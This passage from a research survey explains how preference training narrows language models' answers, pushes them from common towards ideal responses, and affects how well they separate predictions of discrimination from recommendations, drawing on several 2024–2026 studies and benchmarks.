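for every other lottery $\pi'$. In other words, if someone draws one option from each lottery and asks a randomly chosen person to compare them, the option from the maximal lottery wins at least half the time.

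In the example with five people, blue beats both other colours, so the maximal lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is an option. It chooses at random only when no option beats all the others. Suppose one person ranks the colours red, blue, green; a second ranks them green, red, blue; and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

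The researchers tested both rules on Gemma 2, a small base model, by training it on 2,048 simulated comparisons and asking for its favourite colour. With the five-person preferences, standard training with a reward model and PPO made the model answer red almost every time. When green was removed from the options, it answered blue. A method designed to approximate maximal lotteries, which trains the model to give answers that raters prefer to its other answers, produced blue with or without green. When the preferences formed a circle, standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other method produced each colour about a third of the time.

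The experiment used one-word answers and invented preferences, so it confirms the theory in a simple case but doesn't show how the method would affect answers about politics. Maximal lotteries also do little for minorities. The lottery always returns blue, even though two people in five prefer red. Picking a rater at random and using that person's favorite would return blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

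### From a majority to near-certainty

Even when the majority's favorite wins, training can give it a far larger share of the answers than its share of the raters. At the ideal end point of preference training, the odds between two answers are the starting model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the starting model. Suppose the training text and the raters both favor answer A over answer B by 70% to 30%, and the starting model has copied the text. The reward gap is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$, and the final odds are

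$$\frac{7}{3}\times\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the odds are about 5.4 to 1, so A makes up 84% of answers. With $\beta=0.1$, they are about 11,000 to 1, and A makes up more than 99.9%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

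| Starting model's share for A | Raters who prefer A | Final share, $\beta=1$ | Final share, $\beta=0.1$ | Final share, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 99.95% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 51% | 71% | 78% | 99.2% |

B disappears when $\beta$ is small because the reward gained by dropping it exceeds the penalty. In the 70/30 case, raising A's share from 70% to 100% increases the average reward by $0.3\times0.85\approx0.25$. The divergence from the starting model is then $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$, which the training formula multiplies by $\beta$ to give the penalty. At $\beta=1$, the penalty is larger than the gain, but at $\beta=0.1$ it is only 0.036.

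In the extreme case, training virtually disregards minority preferences, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They emphasise that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. It can also come from the starting model, because an answer that model almost never gives may stay rare even if most raters prefer it. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small starting models, the models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this was partly because longer texts have lower probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the starting models had extreme preferences.

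Real training often stops well short of the end point, as PPO often did in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. The formula also treats A and B as single answers, but each opinion can be worded in many ways, and training may narrow the range of wordings more than the range of opinions, or the reverse.

Even without preference training, the model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it every time if it always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature $t$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ before rescaling, has a less extreme effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which again takes 70% to 84%.

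### How much variety models lose

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) compared the word associations of people and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 25 sensitive concepts, such as gender, addiction and suicide. The model answered 20 times for each concept, each time giving the first three words that "came to mind". The human associations came from a large existing dataset. Software placed each set of words in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then measured the distance between each pair of sets. The distances varied about 3.4 times as much among people as among the model's answers.

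That figure measures how much the distances vary, not their average size, so it measures variety only indirectly. Twenty replies from one model are also more like 20 answers from one person than one answer each from 20 people. But the comparison is relevant when a single model answers millions of people. For 22 of the concepts, the model's answers were closer to a typical person's than people's answers were to each other, as one would expect of a model that gives average answers. Durstewitz suggests human feedback as a cause but tested no base model.

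Models can fail to vary their answers even when a prompt calls for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for choosing each of several options equally often. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. This helps explain why models that estimate public opinion fairly well can still be poor stand-ins for the public.

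In fiction, the narrowing shows up as recurring names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives the example of Gemma, which often names characters Elara. It also cites a study in which, after preference training, the answers to 40% to 79% of questions from the TruthfulQA test all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so nothing is lost by giving the same correct answer every time, but the same consistency on a disputed moral question would hide disagreement.

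*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models' answers are sometimes more diverse than the human text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

A narrow default would matter less if users could still get other views by asking for them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also makes those views harder to get. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. In separate runs, they trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor each side of six such differences, holding back all questions about work and family for testing.

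With instruction tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, as expected when every training example favored that side. More surprisingly, they gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect, which was stronger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The ability lasted longer in free-text answers but declined there too.

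Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases, the model could no longer tell which option matched the viewpoint it was supposed to take. The experiment shows that a minority view can become harder to obtain as well as rarer. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided data, so their results don't show that commercial assistants have lost the ability to match options to viewpoints.

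### Objective, data or decoding

Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. attribute it to the training objective's Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that this penalty preserves variety. In its experiments on planning tasks, answers became less and less diverse without the penalty.

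The two claims are compatible. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that with no penalty, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. The penalty therefore slows the narrowing, but at the usual settings it is too weak to keep answers in proportion to the raters' preferences. If the starting model favors neither answer, setting the penalty's weight to $\beta=1$ would reproduce those preferences exactly. Calling the penalty itself the cause is misleading, because the narrowing comes from pursuing a higher reward while the penalty is weak.

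Preference data can also contribute to this narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on findings from cognitive psychology and reports a typicality bias in existing preference datasets, meaning that raters systematically favor familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect.

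A simple calculation shows how a taste for typical text could narrow a model. Suppose raters consider A and B equally good, but an answer's score rises by $\tau$ for each unit of its log probability under the starting model. The end point is then

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\tau/\beta}.$$

If $\tau$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and a 70% lean becomes 84%, even though no rater prefers A for its content. So a slight bias in the data can have a large effect when the objective amplifies it, and an experiment that changes only the data or only the objective may miss how they interact.

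Narrowness can also come directly from the examples a model imitates. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Preference training need not amplify such a habit for it to appear. This fits the observation that variety drops most during instruction tuning in some model families and during DPO in others.

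Decoding, the step that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, explains less of the narrowing. In the tests that called for an even spread, the gap in log probability between the favored option and another sometimes exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities, would still leave odds of over 1,000 to 1, so the narrowness was in the probabilities themselves.

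### Tests of remedies

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it works badly for long answers because it makes every token less predictable, including those needed for grammar. In the 70/30 example with $\beta=0.1$, restoring the original proportions would take a temperature of 11. Slocum and colleagues found that at a temperature of only 1.4, a Mistral model trained with DPO produced fragments of computer code in the middle of a story.

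Slocum and colleagues instead changed the training objective by separating the reward for varied answers from the penalty for answers that the starting model finds improbable. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ in a choice between two, the new end point is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on variety. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, A's share in the 70/30 example would be about 72% instead of 99.99%.

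In tests with 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, this method gave a better balance of variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature, on all nine combinations of measures. Answer quality still fell at high settings of $\alpha$, and the best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality. One possible reason is that raters make mistakes. On HH-RLHF they disagree 37% of the time, and other researchers think much of this is random error. A method that preserves all disagreement keeps some errors that amplifying the majority's choice would filter out.

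Xiao and colleagues derived a similar reward for variety, which in theory makes the model's answers match the reward model's preferences exactly. When they applied it directly to the small model OPT-1.3B, the text became unreadable, because the method also preserved nonsense that had received passable scores from the reward model. Restricting the method to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT compared with standard training. This measure would not detect whether the reward model's preferences differ from people's.

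Another approach changes the direction of the penalty. The usual penalty averages over the answers of the model being trained, so dropping an answer adds little to it. A forward Kullback-Leibler penalty averages over the starting model's answers, so dropping one of them makes the penalty extremely large. On problems with automatically checked answers, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual penalty led to a single style of solution and the forward one to several. For opinions, however, the forward penalty would mainly preserve the starting model's proportions, including any slant. Xiao and colleagues show that changing the type of divergence doesn't generally make a model match the raters.

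Some prompts can produce more variety without further training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask a model to write several answers and state a probability for each. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and use it to choose an answer. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, this came close to true random sampling. These results suggest that models whose answers have narrowed often retain information about the alternatives. But the prompts don't change the answers to ordinary questions, and random choice produces the right mix of opinions only if someone has specified the right proportions.

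Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer set those proportions. A judge model sorts the answers by viewpoint, and training penalises the difference between the resulting mix and a chosen target. At the theoretical optimum, the mix is a weighted geometric average of the target and what standard training would produce. If standard training would produce one viewpoint 99.99% of the time and the target is an even split, equal weights would still leave that viewpoint in 99% of answers. The weight on the target therefore has to be large. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of viewpoints on one cultural difference closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of a different cultural difference.

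The researchers leave open how a developer should choose the target. If a model matches public opinion, one user who asks about abortion could by chance get a supportive answer and the next an opposing one. A balanced answer would show both users that people disagree, but would not express either view as its supporters would.

Developers can also accept a narrow default and restore the model's ability to take other viewpoints on request. Dierking and colleagues trained their most one-sided Llama models to identify which option matched a given viewpoint. After a little of this training, the models followed instructions to take either side on more than 90% of test questions, up from almost none, and largely kept their defaults. But the training questions closely resembled the test instructions, so the models may have learned the format as well as the viewpoints.

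## Whether models answer with what is common or what is ideal

On everyday matters, what most people do can differ from what most people think they should do. For example, most people may watch over three hours of television a day but think that two would be better. A model asked how much television a person watches could give the usual amount, the recommended amount or something in between.

### What people call normal

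In 2017 the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argued that people's idea of what is normal combines what is average with what is ideal. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had earlier found that people judge examples of a category by its average in some contexts and by its ideal in others. Bear and Knobe argued that both affect the same judgement, so people think of a "normal" teacher as somewhat better than the average one.

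A 2020 study by Bear and colleagues collected people's estimates of the average and the ideal for 39 quantities, along with the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, people put the average at 3.38 and the ideal at 1.63, and the first number was 2.87. For hours of sleep, they put the average at 6.69 and the ideal at 7.84, and the first number was 7.32. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 28 of the 39 quantities.

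The study also used an invented activity, flubbing, so that earlier knowledge couldn't affect the answers. About 1,200 people saw 100 amounts of flubbing, each with a health grade. When small amounts got the best grades, the first number that came to mind was lower than people's estimate of the average, and when large amounts did, it was higher. When the best grade went to 50 minutes, close to the average, the two did not differ significantly. The formula that best fitted the answers was

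$$P(x)\propto f(x)\,e^{V(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is how common an amount is and $V(x)$ is how good it is. If two amounts are equally common and one is better by one unit, it comes to mind about 2.7 times as often.

This formula has the same form as the theoretical end point of preference training, with a model's starting probabilities in place of $f$ and the reward divided by $\beta$ in place of $V$. If raters reward approved answers, preference training should therefore push a model's answers from the common towards the approved. The formula gives no reason to expect the same shift in base models, unless their training text already favors the ideal.

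### Measuring the pull towards the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, adapted these experiments for language models, and they published a much larger version as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They put three questions to a model in separate conversations: what the average is, what the ideal is, and simply what the number is. The last answer is the sample. The shift is

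$$\hat\alpha=\frac{(A-S)\times\operatorname{sign}(A-I)}{|A-I|},$$

where $A$ is the model's stated average, $I$ its ideal and $S$ its sample. The sign is $+1$ if the average is above the ideal and $-1$ if it is below. A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. Samples on the other side of the average from the ideal have negative shifts, and samples beyond the ideal have shifts above 1.

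In the researchers' example, GPT-4 put average television watching at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2 hours. Its sample was 2.5 hours. The shift is $(3.5-2.5)/1.5=0.67$, so the sample lay two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. By the same measure, the people in the 2020 study had a shift of 0.29.

The published test covered 500 concepts from areas such as health, schools, money and travel. GPT-4 failed to answer for 10 of them and gave the same figure for the average and the ideal for 46. For the remaining 444, its sample fell on the ideal side of the average 304 times (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

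The measure compares a model only with its own statements, so it needs no data on how much television people watch. But it can miss an ideal that has already affected the stated average. In a run at temperature zero, GPT-4 gave 90 servings of fruit and vegetables a month as both the average and the ideal. People in the 2020 study put the ideal at 95 but the average at 40. If GPT-4's "average" was really a recommendation, the measure understates the ideal's pull on the model's answers.

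### Model size and further training

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives the number of models as 15, but the paper's main comparison lists 14. In that comparison, the scores and significance levels for Claude, Mixtral and Mistral are almost identical to those for three of the Llama models, possibly because of a copying error. The table therefore shows only the Llama models, each as a base model and as the assistant Meta made from it.

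| Model | Samples on the ideal side, base model | Samples on the ideal side, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73% | 78% |

With roughly 450 concepts, chance can move each figure by four or five points, so any one of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But the assistant scored higher than the base model in all five pairs. Larger models also scored higher. Going from the small to the large Llama 3 base model added 12 points, slightly more than further training added to either model.

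Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the pull toward the ideal seems to come from pretraining and that human feedback strengthens it. Their comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of instruction tuning, because the assistants had received both. The researchers also list the origin of the ideals as an open question.

Pretraining could pull a model toward ideal answers even if the model only copies its training text. The numbers that appear most often in text are not necessarily the most common in life. Writing about sleep probably mentions the recommended eight hours more often than the six or seven that many people get. A base model that reproduced this text would answer with the recommendation, and a larger model might do so more often because it has learned the text better.

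The percentages measure how often samples fell on the ideal side but not how far they moved. A model would score 100% even if its samples always moved only one hundredth of the distance to the ideal.

### An invented hobby

In their version of the flubbing experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about a hobby called glubbing. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, and gave each number a grade from A+ to D−. In one condition, doctors recommended glubbing as much as possible, and higher numbers got better grades. In another, doctors warned of serious health risks, and lower numbers got better grades. The control prompt contained no advice and gave the best grades to numbers near the average. They ran each condition 100 times.

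| Condition | Stated average | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Glubbing is healthy | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Glubbing is harmful | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Control | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly in every condition, but its sample still moved towards the better grades. The researchers set both the frequencies and the ideals, so knowledge from training can't explain the difference. When they raised the average in steps from 45 to 545, the samples rose with it and stayed higher when glubbing was healthy than when it was harmful.

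GPT-4's samples shifted much further towards the ideal when glubbing was described as harmful (8.5 hours) than when it was described as healthy (1.8 hours). The warning may have contributed to this difference by describing only "a few minutes every week" as safe, which suggests a low number. The prompt could also be mistaken for a request for advice, because it was full of medical advice and ended by requesting a number "to represent glubbing hours". To test this, the researchers told GPT-4 to make sure its sample followed the distribution. The samples still shifted by about two hours towards the low ideal and nearly three towards the high one.

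Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4. Mistral 7B and Mixtral were less consistent. Their samples moved strongly towards the high ideal, to around 54 hours, but were also slightly above the average when glubbing was harmful. The paper counts Mixtral's result in the harmful condition as significant, although it went in the wrong direction.

### Samples near three

The 2024 version of the study relied largely on 36 of the quantities that Bear and colleagues had used. GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.033). But the samples hardly depended on the topic. For 32 of the 36 quantities, the average sample was between 2 and 6. The average sample was 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, which GPT-4 had estimated at 67%, and 2.88 for the number of dollars a person cheats on taxes.

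GPT-4 put a person's average daily intake at 2,400 calories and the ideal at 2,000, but its sample was 3.7. This counts as a shift of 6 towards the ideal, because the sample is below the average by about six times the gap between the average and the ideal. People in the 2020 study gave 1,859 calories as the first number that came to mind.

Most of the ideals were low, so small answers counted as a pull towards the ideal. GPT-4 put the ideal at zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and bullied students. If it had answered 3 to every question, its samples would have been on the ideal side for 26 quantities. Its real samples were on the ideal side for 24, so the result is not evidence of a pull towards the ideal.

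The prompt asked for the first number that came to mind, and GPT-4 may have responded with an arbitrary small number. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* found that language models struggle to produce reasonable distributions when researchers sample them repeatedly. At temperature zero, GPT-4 answered exactly 3 for 30 of 40 quantities and between 2 and 4 for all 40. In the full results of that run, the television sample is 3.5 hours, the same as the average, but the worked example gives it as 2.5 hours, so the example explains the formula well but is weak evidence.

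The published version fixes part of the problem. Its main test uses 500 concepts, far more than before, and the question about television became "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", without the instruction to give whatever comes to mind. But the paper doesn't report the answers for each concept, so readers can't check whether the samples still cluster around small numbers.

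The wording may also still be a problem. In the early version, the question was about the number of hours of television "for a person to watch", which could mean the number a person should watch. The published question avoids this, but the paper's list of concepts contains entries such as "Number of sugary drinks to consume in a week" and even "Amount of emergency savings recommended for a person". If the prompts used these phrases, some samples were answers to questions about what is advisable.

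The published version also keeps the old samples when it compares GPT-4 with people. It reports a correlation of −0.02 between GPT-4's shifts and people's, and concludes that their values differ. But samples that barely depend on the topic would produce a correlation near zero whatever GPT-4's values were. The stated ideals are better evidence, and GPT-4's mostly agree with people's. For 30 of the 35 quantities in both sets of results, GPT-4 and people put the ideal on the same side of the average.

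GPT-4's ideals look stricter than people's. On average, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at 13.71%, while GPT-4 put it at zero. However, the average can be above zero even if nearly everyone answers zero, so GPT-4 may have given the most common ideal.

### Averages in skewed data

A sample can also fall on the ideal side of the average without any influence from an ideal. Suppose nine people get no parking tickets in a year and a tenth gets ten. The average is one ticket, and nine of the ten people are below it. The ideal is zero tickets, so a model that described one of these people at random would score 90% on the test.

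Many of the 500 concepts are probably skewed this way, because a few people drink, swear or spend far more than the rest. For things that people want more of, such as reading books, the same skew would move samples away from the ideal. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by reporting the results for high and low ideals separately. In the early data, the samples moved towards the ideal for 22 of the 30 quantities with a low ideal but only 2 of the 6 with a high one. Either skewed data or answering 3 to every question would produce this pattern.

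Neither explanation works for glubbing. The numbers given to GPT-4 were spread fairly evenly around their average, and its samples were far from small. The glubbing experiment is therefore the study's best evidence that values can shift a model's answers away from what is common. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions, whose prompts don't include grades and medical advice.

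### Recovery times and good examples

Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and decide how many weeks patients with given symptoms need to recover. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its decision was shifted from its stated average toward the ideal, which was usually shorter. The researchers warn that such a model could discharge patients too early.

Most of these differences were half a week or less, and rounding may explain some of them, because GPT-4's averages usually ended in a half and its ideals and decisions were often whole numbers. For the symptoms of a heart attack, its average was 12.5 weeks, and the ideal and the decision were both 12. In the largest difference, the decision moved away from the ideal: for a patient with thirst, fatigue and blurred vision, the average was 9.5 weeks, the ideal was 4 and the decision was 12.

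The researchers also repeated Bear and Knobe's work on examples of a category. GPT-4 read short descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things, and rated from 0 to 7 how average, how ideal and how good an example each was. An inspiring young teacher who transforms her students' test results scored 1 for average, 7 for ideal and 6.67 as an example of a high-school teacher. A teacher who knows the material but bores the class scored 4.5 for average and only 3.83 as an example.

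The score as an example leaned towards the ideal in 39 of 46 cases. Wording may partly explain this, because one of the three ratings in the score is for being a "good example", which can be read as a judgement of quality. But that explanation is weaker for "prototypical example", and GPT-4 still gave the inspiring teacher 6.5 on that rating. The shifts correlated with people's at 0.33 and went in the opposite direction from people's for only two concepts.

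*AI as Respondent*, presented at a 2026 conference, found a similar result with a different kind of rating task, in which models rated descriptions of families that people had also rated. The models mostly ranked the features of families as people did, but they gave too much weight to harmony and respect, which the paper calls "normative inflation". They also disagreed with each other less than people did.

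### Predicting what players do

If further training pulls models' answers further towards the ideal, assistants should predict people's conduct worse than base models do, at least where people fall short of it. Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on games with several rounds, and base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

The games came in four kinds. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In persuasion, a seller who may know a product's quality recommends it to a buyer over 20 rounds. In ten-round matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose between two actions and a table gives the payoffs. The human participants played against language models, mostly without knowing it.

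At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", as the next word. They correlated these probabilities with what the people had done. They counted a comparison only if both models gave the decision words at least 80% of the probability on average and at least one model's correlation reached 0.3.

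The base models won by more in bargaining than in the matrix games. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically 0.22 higher for the smallest models and 0.36 higher for the largest. In the matrix games, it was only 0.04 to 0.11 higher. The 213 wins are not independent, because many of the 120 pairs come from the same model families. Still, none of the 23 families showed a consistent advantage for the assistants.

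The prompt's format explains part of the difference. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, and assistants received the same text wrapped in the markers that normally separate a user's turns from the assistant's. The base models' advantage fell from 9.7 to 1 in that comparison to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the version with markers. Base models therefore still won about five comparisons in six when the format was the same.

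Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompts told models to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when the prompts described a selfish player. When prompts removed the strict answer format, the base models gave too few usable answers to test.

### Where the assistants predict better

The results reversed on 2,416 single-round games, where the assistants won 57 comparisons to 14. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of \$10 (otherwise \$2) and an 80% chance of \$7 (otherwise \$1). Further training therefore doesn't make models worse at predicting people in general, which would have been the simplest explanation for the main finding.

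Shapira and colleagues attribute both results to the models' normative bias, a tendency to predict that people will follow norms. On their account, these predictions are accurate for simple, isolated choices, where people act much as norms recommend, but less accurate over several rounds, when people retaliate, bluff and build reputations.

The opening rounds of the longer games give some support. In the first round, assistants beat base models 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won all three games by wide margins, 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 respectively.

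The change could also have a cause unrelated to norms. After the first round, the prompt contains a record of the player's moves, and pretraining teaches models to continue patterns in text. A base model could do well by expecting a stubborn player to stay stubborn, without knowing how people usually bargain. The researchers leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history, modelling the opponent or something else.

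### Approved conduct and rational play

"Normative" has two meanings in this study. In the introduction, it means what raters approve of, described there as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. In the analysis of single-round games, it means rational play in the sense of the Nash equilibrium.

The two meanings conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get \$3 each if both cooperate and \$1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect in equilibrium. Most raters would presumably approve of cooperation.

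The assistants won 57 to 14 on single-round dilemmas of this type and by a similar margin, 59 to 12, on "harmony" games, where acting selfishly also produces the best outcome for both players. The study doesn't report whether the assistants expected more cooperation or more defection than the base models in the dilemmas, so the result could fit either meaning. Lotteries involve no other player, so approval of fairness or cooperation can't explain the assistants' advantage there.

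The direct evidence for a move towards the equilibrium is also ambiguous. Across the single-round games, the assistants' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. But people's actual choices correlated with it at 0.62, so a model that became better at predicting people, perhaps because it interpreted the payoff tables more accurately, would also move closer to the equilibrium.

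A clearer test would use games in which people reliably depart from both the equilibrium and the cooperative play that raters approve of. Further training would have taught the assistant rational play if its errors leaned towards the equilibrium, and approved conduct if they leaned towards cooperation.

### Which majority a model copies

Both studies suggest that further training makes a model's answers reflect less of what people commonly do. Among the Llama models, assistants gave numbers that leaned toward the ideal more often than base models did. In long games, assistants were worse than base models at predicting what people did. These results fit the idea that raters reward answers they approve of, but neither study varied the raters or their instructions.

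Whether a base model reproduces common behavior also depends on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues found that base models match people's behavior well when the prompt records a long interaction. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that most base models already lean towards the ideal when the prompt is only a question. These results are compatible because a record of bargaining gives the model evidence of how a particular person behaves, while a question about sleep or television doesn't. The model's answer to such a question depends on the numbers that usually accompany the topic in its training text, many of which are recommendations.

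A model that answers with an ideal can still reflect the majority's views. If most people think they should watch less television, a model that gives a low number may be copying what they approve of rather than what they do. To find out, researchers would need to compare the model's answers with measured behaviour and with the public's own ideals. The television question allows neither comparison, because the model supplies both the average and the ideal.

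## Whether models keep prediction apart from recommendation

Many questions, unlike the one about television, make clear what kind of answer the user wants. Someone who asks "Who is likely to get this job?" wants a prediction, and someone who asks "Who should get it?" wants a recommendation. A model that keeps the two apart can predict that discrimination will happen and still oppose it.

A model can confuse prediction with recommendation in two ways. It can recommend a practice because it is common, for example by recommending the white applicant because employers tend to choose white applicants. Or it can let an ideal distort a forecast, for example by predicting that employers will treat two applicants alike because they ought to. In bargaining experiments by Shapira and colleagues, base models predicted people better than assistants did, even when the prompt plainly asked for a prediction.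 The assistants may have been making the second error.

We can sometimes correctly infer what people should do from what they commonly do, or what they do from what they should do. People in Britain should drive on the left largely because everyone else does, and some employers treat applicants equally because they believe in doing so. The first inference is an error when how common something is has little bearing on whether it is right, and the second is an error when people often fall short of the ideal.

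### One pair of candidates, two questions

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) introduced the most direct test of this ability, the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark. It has 697 pairs of candidates in six domains: hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The candidates in each pair have identical qualifications but differ in race, and usually also in gender, class or age. One belongs to a historically privileged group, typically white men, and the other to a marginalised group.

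Each model answers two questions about every pair. For a job, one question is which candidate will most likely be picked in the real world, and the other is which candidate should be picked if the model makes the final decision. Claude Opus 4.8 labels each answer as favoring the privileged candidate, favoring the marginalized candidate or treating them equally. A refusal to distinguish between them counts as equal treatment.

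The benchmark has three rates. The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of pairs that a model treats equally when deciding. The normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share it treats equally when predicting. The normative-descriptive separation (NDS) is the difference:

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\mathrm{NER}-\mathrm{NLR}.$$

A model's separation is the share of its decisions that treat the candidates equally minus the share of its predictions that do. It is 1 if the model always treats them equally when deciding and never when predicting, and 0 if the two shares are the same. In hiring, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 41% of its decisions and 26% of its predictions, a separation of $0.41-0.26=+0.15$. GPT-5.5 treated them equally in 84 of 150 decisions and in all 150 predictions, a separation of $0.56-1.00=-0.44$.

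| Model | Hiring: equal when deciding | Hiring: equal when predicting | Hiring: separation | Average separation, six domains | Average without "select one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.12 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
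| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The last column shows the effect of one instruction. In hiring, housing and six of the education scenarios, the prompt for decisions ended with "You must select one candidate", so a model could treat the candidates equally only by disobeying. GPT-5.5's negative score in hiring comes entirely from the 66 pairs for which it obeyed. When Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction, GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in every such decision, and its average rose from −0.14 to +0.02. Unless the prompt makes it choose, GPT-5.5 almost never distinguishes between the candidates, whichever question it gets, so its original score doesn't mean that it prefers to discriminate when deciding.

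The benchmark tests only finished assistants, not base models or checkpoints from later training. It therefore can't show whether the assistants learned the distinction between prediction and recommendation in pretraining or from later examples and ratings.

### Which forecasts are right

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the separation score doesn't measure whether a model's predictions are correct, and that some refusals to predict may be reasonable caution. These limitations matter most in criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. All six models treated candidates equally in at least 94% of decisions in those domains, so a model's score there depends almost entirely on how often it predicts unequal treatment.

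In one criminal justice scenario, two men, one white and one Black, have been convicted of loitering. Neither has a criminal record, and the probation department has recommended the same fine and community service for both. The model is asked what sentence each will most likely get. Even if some judges are biased, the most likely sentence for each is probably the recommended one. But a model that predicts this gets a lower separation score than one that predicts a harsher sentence for the Black defendant.

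Claude Opus 4.6 predicted different outcomes for 98% of the customer service pairs, and the better outcome always went to the privileged customer. In one scenario, two customers with identical account histories never received their dining tables. It is hard to believe that the most likely response differs in nearly every case, even though retailers may well treat some customers worse than others. The model may be exaggerating discrimination, much as models exaggerate the differences between groups when given persona prompts. The prompt may also encourage this by listing each person's race, gender and class before the question about what happens in the real world.

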